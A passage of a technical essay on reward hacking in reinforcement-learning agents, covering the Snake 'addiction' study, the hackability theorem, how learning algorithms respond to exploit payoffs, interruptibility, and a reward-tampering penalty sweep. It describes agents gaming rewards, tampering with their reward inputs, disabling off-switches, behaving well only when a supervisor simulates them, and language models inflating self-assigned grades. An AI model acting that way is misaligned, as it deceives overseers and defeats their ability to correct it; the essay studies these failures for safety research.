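*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) was an early attempt to derive a condition of this kind and then test it. The researchers used the video game Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake around a board and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed gives r points and makes the snake one square longer. They added a "drug" that gives k times as many points but makes the snake u squares longer, which makes the rest of the game harder.

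They call an agent addicted if it takes the drug even though the game is worth less afterwards than it would have been after a seed. Write V_drug and V_seed for the value of the game after each. The agent takes the drug when

k·r + γV_drug > r + γV_seed

or equivalently when (k − 1)·r is larger than γ(V_seed − V_drug). This is a break-even condition, with the extra points now on one side and the discounted future loss on the other. Nobody knows the two values in advance, so Behzadan and colleagues replaced the loss with the most it could possibly be, which is the value of all the seeds needed to fill the board. On a board of n × n squares with a snake that starts at length L₀, the condition becomes

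(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

They also required k to be smaller than u, so that the drug pays less than a seed for each square of added length.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 board, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9. In the baseline, the drug gave no reward and added no length. A second set of runs used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and a third used k = 6 and u = 8. The third setting fails the first condition, although the paper states that it satisfies both. The right-hand side of that condition is 64 − 4 = 60, and (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6. Satisfying the condition would require k to be above 55. Since u must be larger than k, a single drug would then make the snake fill nearly the whole board.

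The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the drug could still be the better choice when the condition isn't met. The bound is also very loose because it adds up 60 future seeds without discounting them. With γ = 0.9, even a seed on every step forever would be worth only ten seeds now. None of the runs met the condition, so they can't confirm it.

The two drug settings don't form a payoff sweep either, because k and u changed together. The drug's reward quadrupled and the length it added doubled. Changing u changes how the game plays out under any given policy, so the monotonicity proof doesn't apply to this pair. Agents in both settings ate similar amounts, with slightly more drugs than seeds. The greater reward and the greater harm might have cancelled out, or the learner might have got stuck in the same habit both times. Behzadan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation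 and suggest that the agents were caught in a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve.

The baseline agents ate few drugs, mostly by accident, and scored higher than the agents rewarded for eating them. Agents in the drug settings could have steered around the drugs and earned roughly what the baseline agents earned, so those that ate drugs probably scored lower than they could have. Each setting had 20 training runs of up to 22,000 iterations, and the drug agents had levelled off at poor scores while the baseline agents were still improving. Heavy discounting may also have contributed to the poor scores, since the agents learned with γ = 0.9 but the researchers scored them on total points. The comparison is reasonable evidence that rewarding agents for eating the drug made them eat more of it, but it shows little about how much more they eat as the reward rises.

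The word "addiction" implies more than this. Redish's 2004 model of drug addiction inspired the study. In that model, a drug produces a learning signal that learning can never cancel out, so the brain values the drug more and more. The drug in Snake, by contrast, is an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict exactly. If the agent's value estimates are right and the inequality above holds, taking the drug is the policy with the highest discounted return.

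### Why almost any proxy reward is exploitable in principle

A break-even payoff concerns the best policies. Skalse and colleagues ask more broadly whether the observed reward and the designer's true objective rank any two policies in opposite orders. If so, they call the two reward functions hackable, because an agent could gain reward by switching from one policy to the other while doing worse at what the designer wanted.

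By their main theorem, hackability is almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds if the comparison covers only policies close to optimal, or only nearly deterministic ones.

The loop example shows how strict this is. Suppose the performance function is T, so the designer cares only about reaching the goal quickly, and the tile gives a reward of 0.1. That is far below every break-even payoff, so the best policy still walks straight to the goal. One worse policy loops once and then goes to the goal, scoring 38 on the performance function and 38.1 on the observed reward. Another never touches the tile but wanders until time runs out in 1.4% of episodes, scoring 38.04 on both. The looping policy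 therefore ranks higher than the wandering one on the observed reward but lower on the performance function. A penalty on the tile would create reversals in the other direction, so only a payoff of 0 avoids them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a way that is easier to picture. A policy's return changes smoothly as its action probabilities change, so at every policy, one direction of change raises the observed reward fastest and one raises the true objective fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises the observed reward and lowers the true objective. The directions can coincide at every policy only if the two functions rank all policies the same way.

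Finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies on a small grid, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function on such a set, another exists that ranks some policies differently but never reverses a preference, for instance by treating two unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. In the loop example, T is always a whole number for a deterministic policy, which uses the tile at most 50 times in 100 steps. A tile worth 0.02 or less can therefore add at most 1 point, which is never enough to reverse a ranking. This margin is tiny, and it disappears once policies can act at random, as A2C's do throughout training.

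Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition may be too strict. The definition treats payoffs of 0.1 and 100 alike, although only a payoff of 100 makes the best policy on the loop grid ignore the goal. The break-even calculation is much more useful than the theorem for predicting what a perfect optimizer does.

The theorem is more relevant to agents that are still learning, because their policies are imperfect for most of training. An agent that gets lost on 2% of its walks to the goal would raise its return more by becoming reliable than by looping. But if it finds a reliable policy that also loops once, that policy has a higher return than its current one even at a payoff of 0.1, and training can reinforce the loop along with the reliability.

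## How learning algorithms turn payoffs into behaviour

An optimal agent on the loop grid abandons the goal for the tile at one exact payoff, b = 2.8 in an episode of 100 steps. Trained agents usually change over more gradually. A simple model of the gradual change is the softmax policy, which chooses each option with probability proportional to

exp(return / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how large a difference in return has to be before it matters. Looping for the whole episode returns 50b − 100 and walking to the goal returns 40, so the probability of looping is

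1 / (1 + exp(−50(b − 2.8)/τ)).

With τ = 5, this comes to 27% at b = 2.7, 50% at 2.8 and 73% at 2.9. The response curve is S-shaped, rising from about 5% at b = 2.5 to about 95% at 3.1. A temperature close to 0 turns the curve back into a step, and a very high one flattens it towards 50% at every value of b.

The 50 in the formula is the number of times the agent can use the exploit. It makes the curve steep because every extra 0.1 on the tile adds 5 points to the return from looping. The climb from 10% to 90% takes only 0.44 points of payoff. If the agent could use the exploit just once, the same climb would take 22 points at the same temperature. With the same learner, an experimenter who tests payoffs one point apart would therefore see a sudden jump for the repeatable exploit and a gradual rise for the single-use one.

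The midpoint can also move away from the break-even payoff when one behaviour can happen in more ways than the other. Suppose the softmax chooses among whole sequences of moves, the tile sits in a dead end next to the start, and the goal is five squares across and five down. There are then 252 equally short routes to the goal and one way to loop for the whole episode. If we count only those sequences, the honest behaviour and looping are equally likely at b = 3.35.

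### Where the gradual rise comes from

An agent that maximizes its average return plus τ times the entropy of its choice follows the softmax formula exactly. A2C's entropy bonus works only roughly like this, because it applies to each move and not to a single choice between two plans. Leike and colleagues started the bonus's weight between 0.01 and 0.1. With their reward scaling, a weight of 0.1 on a grid with a 50-point goal corresponds loosely to a temperature of about 5 in the original points. They reduced the weight during training in some grids, including the off-switch, and kept it constant in others, including the boat race. The same algorithm could therefore have a steeper response curve in one grid than in another for reasons unrelated to the exploits.

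An S-shaped curve can also appear when no individual agent mixes its behaviour. Suppose each training run ends with an estimate of the difference in return between looping and going to the goal, and the agent always takes the option with the higher estimated return. If the errors in these estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, 27% of runs loop at b = 2.7 and 73% at b = 2.9. Averaged over all agents and episodes, the results look identical to the softmax curve. Each agent's exploit rate across episodes distinguishes the two cases. At b = 2.9, it would be near 73% for every softmax agent, but near 0% or 100% for each agent that always follows its estimate.

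Short training produces a slope as well. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the average return. When such a method chooses between two options and currently picks the exploit with probability p, the average push on its preference is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in return).

Training moves towards whichever option has the higher expected return, the exploit or the intended behaviour, and the size of the difference affects only how fast. Near the break-even payoff the difference is small, so runs that stop early have not yet settled on either option.

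*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this kind of sharpening in language models that had to decide after a failure whether to switch away from a familiar action. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged, switching about as often as a Bayesian reasoner would. Afterwards, they switched more where switching led to more reward and less where it did not. But when the earlier training text had made switching rare, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

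### Valuing an action by what follows it

So far the learner has put the right return on each option, give or take some noise. Some algorithms systematically put a different return on the same option. The clearest contrast is between Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods that keep an estimate, Q, of the return from each action in each state. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new state, each method moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

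- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q in the new state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent takes next)

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the return from acting as well as possible from then on, even if the agent is currently behaving differently. Sarsa is on-policy, so it estimates the return from the agent's own behaviour, including its random exploratory moves. Policy-gradient methods such as A2C are normally on-policy too, because they learn from the returns that followed the agent's own actions.

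DeepMind's whisky and gold grid makes this technical difference visible. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the gold and can earn 5 more by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it makes nine moves in ten at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. The observed reward and the performance function match in this grid, so drinking is an exploit only in the loose sense of an unintended way to collect 5 points.

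A simpler version shows how much the two valuations differ. The agent starts at the closed left end of a corridor one square wide, with the gold five squares to the right and the flask at its feet. It loses 1 point per step, and drinking takes no time. A sober agent moves at random 20% of the time, as in DeepMind's setup, and random moves are equally likely in all four directions. With no discounting or time limit, a sober agent takes 6.2 steps on average to reach the gold, and a drunken one takes 31.1. Q-learning bases both values on 5 steps, the length of the shortest path.

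| | Q-learning's value | Sarsa's value |
|---|---|---|
| Drink, then go to the gold | 5 + 50 − 5 = 50 | 5 + 50 − 31.1 = 23.9 |
| Leave the flask, go to the gold | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 6.2 = 43.8 |

The Q-learning agent drinks the whisky, but the Sarsa agent does not. In a sweep of the whisky reward, Q-learning would start drinking as soon as the reward rose above 0, while Sarsa would start only at about 25. The two learners therefore have different break-even payoffs in the same environment. Between these values, the Q-learning agent drinks even though this lowers the return it actually gets.

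Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, which uses a version of the Q-learning update, learned to drink the whisky, while the same network with a Sarsa update learned to walk around it. To get the first result, they had to switch off one of Rainbow's usual features, which adds up the rewards from three real steps before using its estimate of later rewards. Those steps include the random moves that the whisky causes, so with the feature on, the agent quickly learned to avoid drinking. Knowing that a learner is off-policy is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. The researchers didn't run A2C in this grid because it doesn't explore by substituting random moves at a set rate.

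### Interruptions

An agent that learns from the rewards it actually receives can learn the wrong behaviour when a human sometimes intervenes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than one sorted box, and the robot learns to stay in. The designer's rewards still favour going out, but the interventions have lowered the effective payoff. The robot would learn to stay in whenever interventions spoiled more than 40% of the trips.

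Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its learning tends towards the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. They model an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy, so that it doesn't count as part of the environment. They also keep the probability of an override below 1 during learning and let it approach 1 only gradually, because an agent that is always interrupted at a certain point can't learn what lies beyond it.

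Their proof that Sarsa fails uses two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it can earn another 1 and continue. Always taking the larger reward is worth 2, and always staying is worth 1.8. Overrides happen only in the second state, where they force an action that earns 0. If they happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and keeps choosing it, because its target uses the best available action regardless of the override. Sarsa's estimates include the forced action, so it learns to stay in the first state, where it is never interrupted. A small change fixes this by sampling the next action in Sarsa's target from its own policy instead of using the forced action. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, have an equally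 easy fix.

This explains the off-switch result described earlier. With the same route lengths, an on-policy learner compares 36 points for pressing the button with −30 for not pressing it. Q-learning compares 36 with 40, provided it attributes the lost episodes to the forced move, because the agent's own move, left, then keeps the high value it earned in the uninterrupted episodes. If the code recorded "left" as the action that failed, the interruptions would lower that value and pressing the button would start to look worthwhile.

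### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that behaviour in both grids depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit of long training, rather than on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy, as Leike and colleagues had explained it. They built two versions of Sarsa that differ in the next action used in the target. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment executed, while Virtual Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair. Both are on-policy, yet Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

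They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a whole policy and moves towards those with higher total reward. In simplified versions of DeepMind's two grids, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Every algorithm got one grid right and the other wrong, because it either took changed actions into account in both grids or ignored them in both. A designer can get both right with Q-learning by coding the interruption as an override and the effect of the whisky as part of the environment. The learned behaviour therefore depends on a programming decision that doesn't affect any payoff.

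A third experiment assigns payoffs to exploitation under supervision. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. For real, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and all 100 runs of each algorithm agreed. The average returns below follow from the payoffs.

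| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets caught | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Real | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

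Only the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest return, and that policy passes inspection by behaving well in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agents may be preferable, because the supervisor can see from their constant attempts to exploit the reward that it is flawed.

Raising the penalty in this experiment from 3 to 300 wouldn't deter Q-learning agents from trying to exploit, because Q-learning attributes the penalty to the action "abort" and keeps valuing "exploit" at 3. An experimenter running a payoff sweep would see attempts to exploit at every penalty and might wrongly conclude that the agents don't respond to consequences. Subtracting the penalty directly from the reward for exploiting would stop the attempts once the penalty passed 1 point.

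Policy gradients don't necessarily behave like either group. Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment designed to favour whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the first action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its probability about evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt don't fully explain its behaviour. These were all small, exact versions of the algorithms, so it is less certain how closely large neural-network learners follow them.

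### Clipped rewards

Many learning algorithms change the size of a reward before learning from it. DQN, the algorithm that Rainbow extends, clipped every reward in Atari games to between −1 and 1. With clipping, a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in *Ms. Pac-Man* counts the same as any other positive reward, so the algorithm mostly learns to collect rewards often. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour, and propose adaptively rescaling the learning targets instead.

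On the loop grid with the closing door, clipping works out like this:

1. The last step to the goal brings 50 − 1 = 49, which becomes 1. The nine steps before it bring −1 each, so the goal route is worth −8 where it used to be worth 40.
2. Stepping onto the tile brings b − 1, which clipping leaves alone up to b = 2. Stepping off brings −1. Up to b = 2, the full loop is still worth 50b − 100.
3. The two are equal when 50b − 100 = −8, at b = 1.84.
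4. Above b = 2, stepping onto the tile always counts as 1, so the full loop is worth 0 at every payoff.

Clipping lowers the break-even payoff from 2.8 to 1.84. Between those two values, a learner that perfectly maximizes its clipped reward exploits even though the exploit yields less unclipped reward than the task. Clipping also makes all payoffs above 2 equivalent for the learner, so its behaviour would not change across a sweep from 3 to 100.

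### Normalized advantages

Policy-gradient methods often learn from an action's advantage, which is its return minus a baseline such as the average return. Advantage normalization divides the advantages in a batch by their spread. GRPO, a common method for training language models, does this within a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

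Take a group of eight answers in which a single exploit earns b and the others earn 0.

1. The mean is b/8.
2. The exploit lies 7b/8 above the mean, and each of the other seven lies b/8 below it.
3. The average squared deviation is (49b² + 7b²)/(8 × 64) = 7b²/64, so the standard deviation is b√7/8, or about 0.33b.
4. The exploit's advantage is (7b/8) ÷ (b√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. Each of the others gets −0.38.

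The payoff cancels out, so an exploit that earns 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one that earns 1,000. This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by 8. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses the sample version, which divides by 7 and gives a lone rewarded answer a normalised reward of 2.47. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the payoff fails to cancel only when it is extremely small.

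The exploit's payoff matters once the group contains another rewarded answer. Suppose one honest answer earns 1, one exploit earns b and the remaining six earn 0.

| b | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.63 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −0.35 |

Doubling the payoff from 1 to 2 changes the exploit's advantage far more than multiplying it by ten from 10 to 100. A high payoff mainly lowers the honest answer's advantage. Once the payoff b exceeds 7, the honest answer's reward falls below the group's mean, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct and earned its full reward.

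These learners respond to relative payoffs, so multiplying every reward in the table by ten would change nothing. They also respond only to rewards that appear in the group. In a group with no honest success, even an exploit worth a tenth of the honest reward gets the full advantage of 2.65. Lyu and colleagues find a related effect, in which an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. Normalization may also be one reason why the size of the bonus had so little effect on how fast the shortcut spread in the rubric-graded runs described earlier.

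The same arithmetic applies to small environments when a learner normalizes returns over a batch of episodes. If one episode in eight loops on the tile and seven go straight to the goal, looping gets a normalized return of −2.65 at any payoff below 2.8 and +2.65 at any payoff above it. Looping earns half a point more than the goal at b = 2.81 and 4,860 points more at b = 100, but the learner reinforces it equally strongly in both cases. A response curve from this learner would probably rise sharply at the break-even payoff and stay flat afterwards. Real batches are less uniform and contain several kinds of episode.

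### Reading a flat curve

A flat response curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is indifferent to reward. The learner may have clipped the rewards, capped its value estimates, normalized away the size of the payoff or assigned a penalty to the wrong action. Anyone publishing a sweep should report the payoffs, the clipping range, any fixed scaling, whether normalization uses a group, a batch or a running average, the entropy weight and its schedule, and which action the learner updates when something overrides its choice.

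Normalization can also be useful in a sweep because it removes the larger updates that larger payoffs ordinarily produce. In the batch with one looping episode, the update is the same size whether the payoff is above or below the break-even value of 2.8, and only its sign changes. If exploitation rises at that value under this learner, larger updates can't explain the rise.

The surest check is to repeat the sweep with a second learner that treats rewards differently, because if both learners clip rewards at 1, tile payoffs of 3 and 100 both become 1. On a ten-by-ten grid, tabular Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa take little compute to run side by side. A policy-gradient learner can also run once with full normalization and once with only the mean subtracted. In the second case, the lone exploit's advantage is 0.875 times its payoff, so it keeps growing as the payoff rises.

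## An experiment that put a price on tampering

Metoyer gave agents an action that tampers with their reward, imposed a fixed penalty for each use, and trained 20 seeds at each of four penalty levels. Nearly all the agents failed their task at the two lower levels, and every agent solved it at the two higher levels. Solving the task earned more than failing it at all four levels, so a perfect optimizer would always have solved it.

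### Three needs and a reset

The experiments use two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball within 270 steps. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares in front of it. An agent that succeeds at step t out of a limit of T gets a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, and one that fails gets 0. A DoorKey agent therefore gets 0.98 if it succeeds in 17 steps and 0.1 if it takes all 640.

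Metoyer added a second reward, loosely modelled on bodily needs such as hunger. The needs are three numbers between 0 and 1, called explore, grasp and open. Each starts an episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step. A view that the agent hasn't yet seen in the episode lowers explore by 0.1. Picking something up lowers grasp to 0, and opening, closing or unlocking the door does the same for open. (In KeyCorridor, only the key and the locked door count.) The sum of the squares is the drive:

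D = explore² + grasp² + open²

At each step the agent's reward is the amount by which D has fallen, so picking up an object when grasp is 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25. If nothing relieves a need, D rises and the reward is slightly negative.

The exploit is an action named "done", which normally has no effect in either task. In the tampering runs, it sets all three needs to 0, so the agent receives the whole drive as reward at once, which is 0.75 on the first step. This is reward tampering because the agent changes the reward function's inputs.

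### Why relief can't pay more than 0.75

Over an episode of T steps without discounting, the relief rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The intermediate drive values cancel. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below 0, so the total is at most 0.75. An agent that resets its needs every ten steps gains nothing from the later presses, because each one only restores what the agent lost while its needs were growing again.

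Discounting doesn't raise the limit. With a discount factor γ, each middle drive D_t contributes −γᵗ⁻¹D_t when the agent arrives at it and +γᵗD_t when the agent leaves it. The sum is −(1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹D_t, which is never positive. The proof holds for any policy, with or without the reset.

This reward closely resembles potential-based shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus equal to the discounted change in some quantity that depends only on the state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts the theorem that such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. But when episodes end, the return contains an extra term, which here is the drive left over at the end, and the agent can influence it. Metoyer's reward also omits the discount factor that the theorem needs. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that solving the task is still best, so this has to be checked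 separately.

An episode that fails the task earns no task reward, so its total return can't exceed the 0.75 limit. If some route that solves the task earns more than that, every optimal policy solves it. Metoyer used a program to find the shortest solution in each of 200 layouts per task, then replayed those solutions with the needs switched on. With g = 1/160 and γ = 0.99, the shortest DoorKey solution returned at least 1.419 in every layout. Adding tampering to these routes, by pressing the reset at the start and sometimes again just before the goal, raised the minimum to 1.481.

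Fast-growing needs were the hardest case. At g = 1/20, needs rise from 0.5 to 1 in ten steps, and the shortest solution earned at most 0.75 in 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once along the way raised the return to at least 0.966 in every layout. The best route at this growth rate therefore usually includes one repeated pick-up, but it still solves the task.

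Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments, for an agent that knows the whole layout. The trained agents had to look for the key, but the search seems to have added few steps, since agents without the reset took about 20 steps to solve DoorKey at g = 1/160, compared with a median of 17 for the shortest solutions.

Other tampering experiments give the agent an incentive to abandon the task. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) derive conditions under which controlling the reward channel always beats doing the task, and find that language models inflate the grades they give themselves when those grades set their reward. In Metoyer's setup, by contrast, an agent that tampers instead of solving the task earns less reward.

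### What the agents learned

The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each seed ran for 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Metoyer used the same seeds with and without the reset, and ran DoorKey with advantage normalization on and off.

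| Task and settings | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, normalization on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, normalization off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/40, normalization on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/40, normalization off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, g = 1/160, normalization on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agent solved the task in 2 of 80 seeds with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In the nine seeds that failed without the reset, the agent had learned to farm the key, which is a separate exploit. The KeyCorridor result was worse than Metoyer had predicted, which was 6 solved seeds out of 20.

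With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds. At g = 1/160, adding the needs raised this to all 20, while adding both the needs and the reset lowered it to 1. Adding needs that the agent could fill for itself was therefore worse than adding none. With normalization off, this comparison isn't possible because agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey.

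The agents with the reset still acted almost at random at the end of training. Entropy, which measures how random a policy is, can be at most 1.946 with seven actions. In the four DoorKey settings, these agents' median entropy at the end of training was between 1.844 and 1.935, compared with 0.067 to 1.138 for agents without the reset. The agents with the reset had the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and most of their episodes ran nearly to the time limit.

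When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they did keep their needs low, collecting 93–96% of the maximum relief. But their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solving routes earn.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments didn't test, starts from the fact that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to collect almost all the relief. This leaves little to gain from pressing better, and when normalization rescales each batch, the frequent relief rewards mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had shown any real improvement before declining. The others seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning to return to it.

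The reset may also do harm by removing the rewards that guide the agent through the task. At g = 1/160, picking up the key around the tenth step normally gives a reward of about 0.32. Ten steps after a press, it gives 0.004, because the grasp need has hardly grown back. An agent that presses often therefore learns from little more than the task reward. But agents trained on the task reward alone still solved the task in 11 seeds, so losing the other rewards can't explain the whole collapse.

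### Four prices

For the penalty sweep, Metoyer kept DoorKey at g = 1/160 with normalization on and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each press.

| Price per press | Seeds solved | Presses per step (median) | Seeds averaging at least one press per episode | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 | 20 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 | 19 of 20 | 627 steps |
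| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 | 7 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 0 of 20 | 22 steps |

Metoyer calculated the best policy on a simplified grid. This policy presses once, on the first step, if the penalty for pressing is below 0.0114, and never presses if the penalty is higher. It reaches the goal in either case. The threshold is low because a reset without a penalty improves the best return by only 0.012. Pressing at the start brings relief only a few steps sooner than the key and the door would.

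A perfect optimizer would therefore solve the task 100% of the time at every penalty, and would go from one press per episode to none as the penalty increased. PPO's solve rate instead rose from 5% to 100% over the same range. At a penalty of 0.01, PPO still pressed about 27 times per episode, while the best policy presses once.

The 0.0114 threshold is only a rough guide to the real task, because it comes from the simplified grid, which measures 7 × 5 squares and has a fixed layout, no time limit and no explore need. In the real task the first press relieves three needs instead of two, so the threshold should be higher. Metoyer's replayed routes suggest how much higher. In the layout where the shortest solution earns 1.419, pressing once at the start and then following the same path earns at least 1.477. On that route, pressing raises the total reward for penalties up to about 0.06.

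Both numbers fall between 0.01 and 0.1, where Metoyer tested no prices. All the recovery happened within that tenfold gap, but the data don't show whether it was a sudden jump at the optimizer's threshold, a jump somewhere else, or a gradual climb. Because the gap is so wide, the threshold's position inside it is not much evidence that the agents were responding to the threshold.

A different calculation also places the change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press. An agent that presses on 6.1% of steps makes about 6 presses per episode after discounting and collects about 0.69 in relief. At 0.01 per press, the penalties total 0.06, so the agent can continue almost as before. At 0.1, they would total 0.61 and cancel most of the relief. Occasional pressing could therefore have stopped being worthwhile without the agent first getting close to the optimal policy.

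Testing five intermediate prices to fill the gap would take about an hour and a half. Metoyer completed the 43 runs in rounds 2 to 5 of the project in 12.8 hours, or about 18 minutes per run, on one desktop-class computer without a graphics processor.

Metoyer expected the agents to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1, with only 3 seeds solving the task. The penalty worked better than that, but having the reset available still lowered the success rate. Averaged over all of training, the rate was 0.90 without the reset, 0.82 with a penalty of 1 and 0.60 with a penalty of 0.1. The agents had to learn to leave the reset alone, and they learned this more slowly when the penalty was lower.

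### Presses per episode and presses per step

Before the experiments, Metoyer defined a "tamperer" as an agent that presses at least once per episode and a "looper" as one that presses more than five times. All 80 DoorKey agents with a free reset met both definitions, mostly because the episodes were long. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so meeting the definitions is weak evidence that an agent had learned to tamper.

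The results look different when measured by presses per step. An agent choosing at random would press on 14.3% of steps. At g = 1/160, the agents pressed less often than that, on 6.1% of steps with normalization and 9.6% without it. At g = 1/40, they pressed more often, on 27.0% of steps with normalization and 18.9% without it.

The apparent effect of the price also depends on whether one counts presses per episode or per step. Between a price of 0 and a price of 0.1, median presses per episode fell from 38.6 to 0.36, roughly a hundredfold drop, while presses per step fell about sixfold. The rest of the per-episode drop came from episodes becoming 18 times shorter once agents could solve the task, so counting presses per episode greatly overstates how much tampering the price deterred.

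Agents that press less often than chance can still have learned to use the reset, since an occasional press is enough and extra presses gain almost nothing. With normalization on, the agents pressed 4.4 times as often when the needs grew 4 times as fast. In both cases a need would rise only to about 0.1 between presses, which suggests that training had adjusted the timing of the presses to the growth rate. Training overshot at first, with the agents pressing on 25% of steps at g = 1/160 and 71% at g = 1/40 after 200,000 steps, before settling at the lower rates.

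A comparison with chance can mislead too, because trained agents rarely use their actions evenly. The runs without tampering give a better baseline, because the "done" action was still available in them but did nothing. In three of the four DoorKey settings, agents used the action far less when it did nothing. In the fourth, at g = 1/160 without normalization, they used it on 8.1% of steps when it did nothing and 9.6% when it reset their needs. This small difference is weak evidence that the agents had learned to use it to reset their needs, even though all 20 failed the task.

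Episode length distorted the farming counts in the same way. Metoyer first labelled an agent a farmer if it made more than five pick-ups or door changes per episode, whether or not these earned a reward. In a control where each event was rewarded only once, that rule labelled all ten agents as farmers because they were prolonging their episodes, which gave them time for many pick-ups. Metoyer later applied the label only in runs that rewarded repeats.

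### Farming the key

Without the reset, an agent can still exploit the needs by dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up relieves the grasp need, and the next one brings more relief when the needs grow faster. Metoyer varied this growth rate in DoorKey with normalization on. The two settings with 10 seeds come from an earlier round that used a slightly different rule for counting farmers.

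| Growth per step | Seeds that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 10 of 10 |

The trend is clear, although the difference between 1/60 and 1/40 could be chance. Under the later counting rule, one of the ten seeds at 1/20 counts as having solved the task.

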